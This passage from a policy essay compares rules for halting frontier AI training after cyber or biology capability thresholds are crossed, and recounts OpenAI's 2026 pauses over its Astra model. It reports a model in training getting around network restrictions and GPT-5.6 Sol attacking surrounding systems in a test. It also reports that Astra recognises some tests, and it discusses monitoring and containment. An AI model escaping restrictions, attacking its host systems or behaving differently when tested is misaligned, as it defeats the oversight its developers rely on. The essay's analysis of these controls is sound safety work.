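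Nobody has measured f. One small experiment shows that extra exploit training raises a model's score, but the models that lead in cyberattack are also very strong in general. Adopting the rule is therefore a gamble that developers' choices matter most. If they do, this rule costs developers by far the least, because a company can go on improving everything its ordinary customers pay for. If not, a dangerous model stays in training while the public wrongly believes that someone has dealt with it.

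Verifying a halt is also difficult, because practice at finding and repairing software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. A company could describe most of its cyber training as ordinary software work. An inspector would have to read the training tasks, which companies guard closely.

The approach suits autonomy better because the risky activity is easier to specify. Amodei's fourth principle is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The company could still sell the model or use it for other work, such as security research. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on models that advance the frontier.

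Lifland estimated the effects with his group's forecasting model. If every company applied the 60-to-90-day period to every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later (the median of a wide range). A 14-day period applied the same way would delay it by about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. These results come from one group's model, but the contrast is large enough to matter for any halt, because stopping big training runs gains little time if the company's AI systems keep doing research during the halt.

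Fist and colleagues propose something similar at a larger scale. Governments would set thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a threshold was crossed, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The line between these kinds of work would be hard to enforce. Anthropic's 14-day rule, for example, exempts alignment, security and safety research, and Tech Trenches complains that the company decides for itself which work qualifies.

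### Wait for a second crossing

Requiring more than one crossing before halting a whole industry makes a false alarm less likely. Suppose five companies take the same cyber test and each has an independent 5% chance of a false crossing. The chance of at least one false crossing is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, while the chance of two or more is about 2%. A fault in the test could still produce several false crossings together, for example if the test used software flaws that every model had seen in training.

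Two developers crossing the threshold is also better evidence than one that the whole industry is advancing, as the sharp gains of both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggested in April 2026.

But under this rule the halt starts only once two companies have dangerous models, which is the situation a halt is supposed to prevent. A keeps training past the threshold for four months, until testers confirm that B has crossed it too. C then stops for two months although it is no nearer the threshold than before. B would also have a reason to delay its own tests, since confirming its crossing would stop everyone, including B.

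A halt that requires crossing thresholds in two domains works less well if developers are uneven. A company that concentrated on cyberattack could far exceed the cyberattack threshold for a year without triggering a halt, because it came nowhere near the biology threshold. A company with balanced skills might trigger one at a much lower level of danger. The two-domain rule makes sense only for harms that need both skills, for example if regulators feared autonomous attacks more than either long tasks or cyber skill alone. Even then, regulators would do better to define and test the combination directly.

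### What OpenAI stopped because of Astra

OpenAI is the only developer so far to have crossed a cyber threshold of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber concerns. OpenAI also voluntarily informed the White House. The company made several other pauses in the same months, most of them after security incidents, which are easy to confuse with this one.

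| Date in 2026 | Cause | What OpenAI stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face break-in | Research runs in which models could execute code or use internet tools | Limited code execution returned fairly quickly; OpenAI then reviewed each kind of work |
| After the break-in | Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks |
| Until 28 August | Both the break-in and the Astra finding | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Several weeks |
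| From 7 August | Astra might be at Critical | Internal Astra work below a new security standard | Much of it still stopped on 18 August |
| From 20 September | A model in training got around network restrictions | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

Only the 7 August pause resulted from the Astra finding alone. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the general slowdown to both the Astra finding and the break-in, but does not specify how much of the delay each caused. The 11-day figure for September comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety policies.

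The Astra pause was partial from the start, because work could continue if it met stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the model's parameters. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluation. By 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, it had restarted the large training run and was holding back only some smaller experiments.

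The restrictions on release lasted longer. OpenAI first limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders later. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only selected, vetted customers could use it, and that wider access for approved customers would follow.

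No rival publicly stopped training because of Astra. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry in September to slow its capability gains, but the step Anthropic took on its own was to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic later delayed pretraining to strengthen alignment and the protection of its models' parameters. InfoCom reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch the decision was independent of any security incident. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, four weeks after OpenAI's Critical rating.

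OpenAI has since complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Its experience is good evidence that a company will stop some work, at least for weeks, when its own rules require it. It is also evidence that other companies won't stop unless a rule requires them to, but this is only one case, and OpenAI resumed so soon that rivals had little time to respond.

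The five rules would have treated the episode differently. A worldwide halt would have stopped every frontier developer in August or September, including several whose cyber skill was months behind. A halt for only the developer that crossed the threshold would have resembled what OpenAI did, but with an outside body deciding when it could resume. Testing every developer would have been the most informative, because Anthropic had been well ahead of OpenAI at developing exploits as recently as July and nobody had compared their newest models. A rule that required two developers to cross the threshold would have had no effect on 1 September, since no rival had declared a comparable cyber level. A ban on cyber training might have held back GPT-6 Cyber but not necessarily Astra, if OpenAI is right that the finding came with significant gains in coding agents.

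### When can a remedy replace a halt?

A halt gives developers time, but it does not make the model that triggered it less dangerous. Developers have less reason to halt if they have a remedy that works sooner or lets training continue safely.

The most promising design is for biology. A company can filter hazardous documents out of the training data, and in experiments on small models this removed much of the targeted knowledge with little loss of other abilities. If A had crossed the threshold in biology instead of cyberattack, a regulator could let B and C continue on condition that they filtered the data for their next models, and let A train a filtered successor while it kept the existing model from the public. Nobody would have to stop all training for six months, and inspectors could check the filter before a run began.

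The remedy doesn't change a model that has already crossed the threshold, protects open-weight models less well, and may stop working as models improve. Permission to continue should therefore expire, and the company should have to pass a new test of the finished model to renew that permission.

Filtering training data is much less promising for cyberattack, because the hazard comes largely from ordinary programming skill. A filter strict enough to remove that skill would ruin the product, and a lighter one would leave the model able to find new software flaws. The available measures leave the skill in place and control how the model uses it.

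OpenAI distinguishes between cyber harm that criminals could cause using a model like Astra and harm that the model might cause by taking unauthorised action by itself. For criminal use, refusals and restricted access can replace a halt on training, because criminals can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. But refusals are imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation leaves out OpenAI's filters and account checks, which add further protection.

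Restricting release does nothing about the second danger, which exists as soon as the company runs the model internally. The remedies for that danger are alignment training, isolation and monitoring. OpenAI built a test with tempting security targets, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about unsupervised behaviour because Astra can recognise some tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, which is a small burden compared with stopping training for months.

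A regulator could accept these controls in place of a halt if it could inspect them while the model was running, as Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to do. But it would then be relying on containment, which can fail all at once if someone steals the model or finds a gap in the network. Someone who stole Astra would get the whole skill, whereas a model trained on filtered biology data would lack most of the hazardous knowledge even if stolen.
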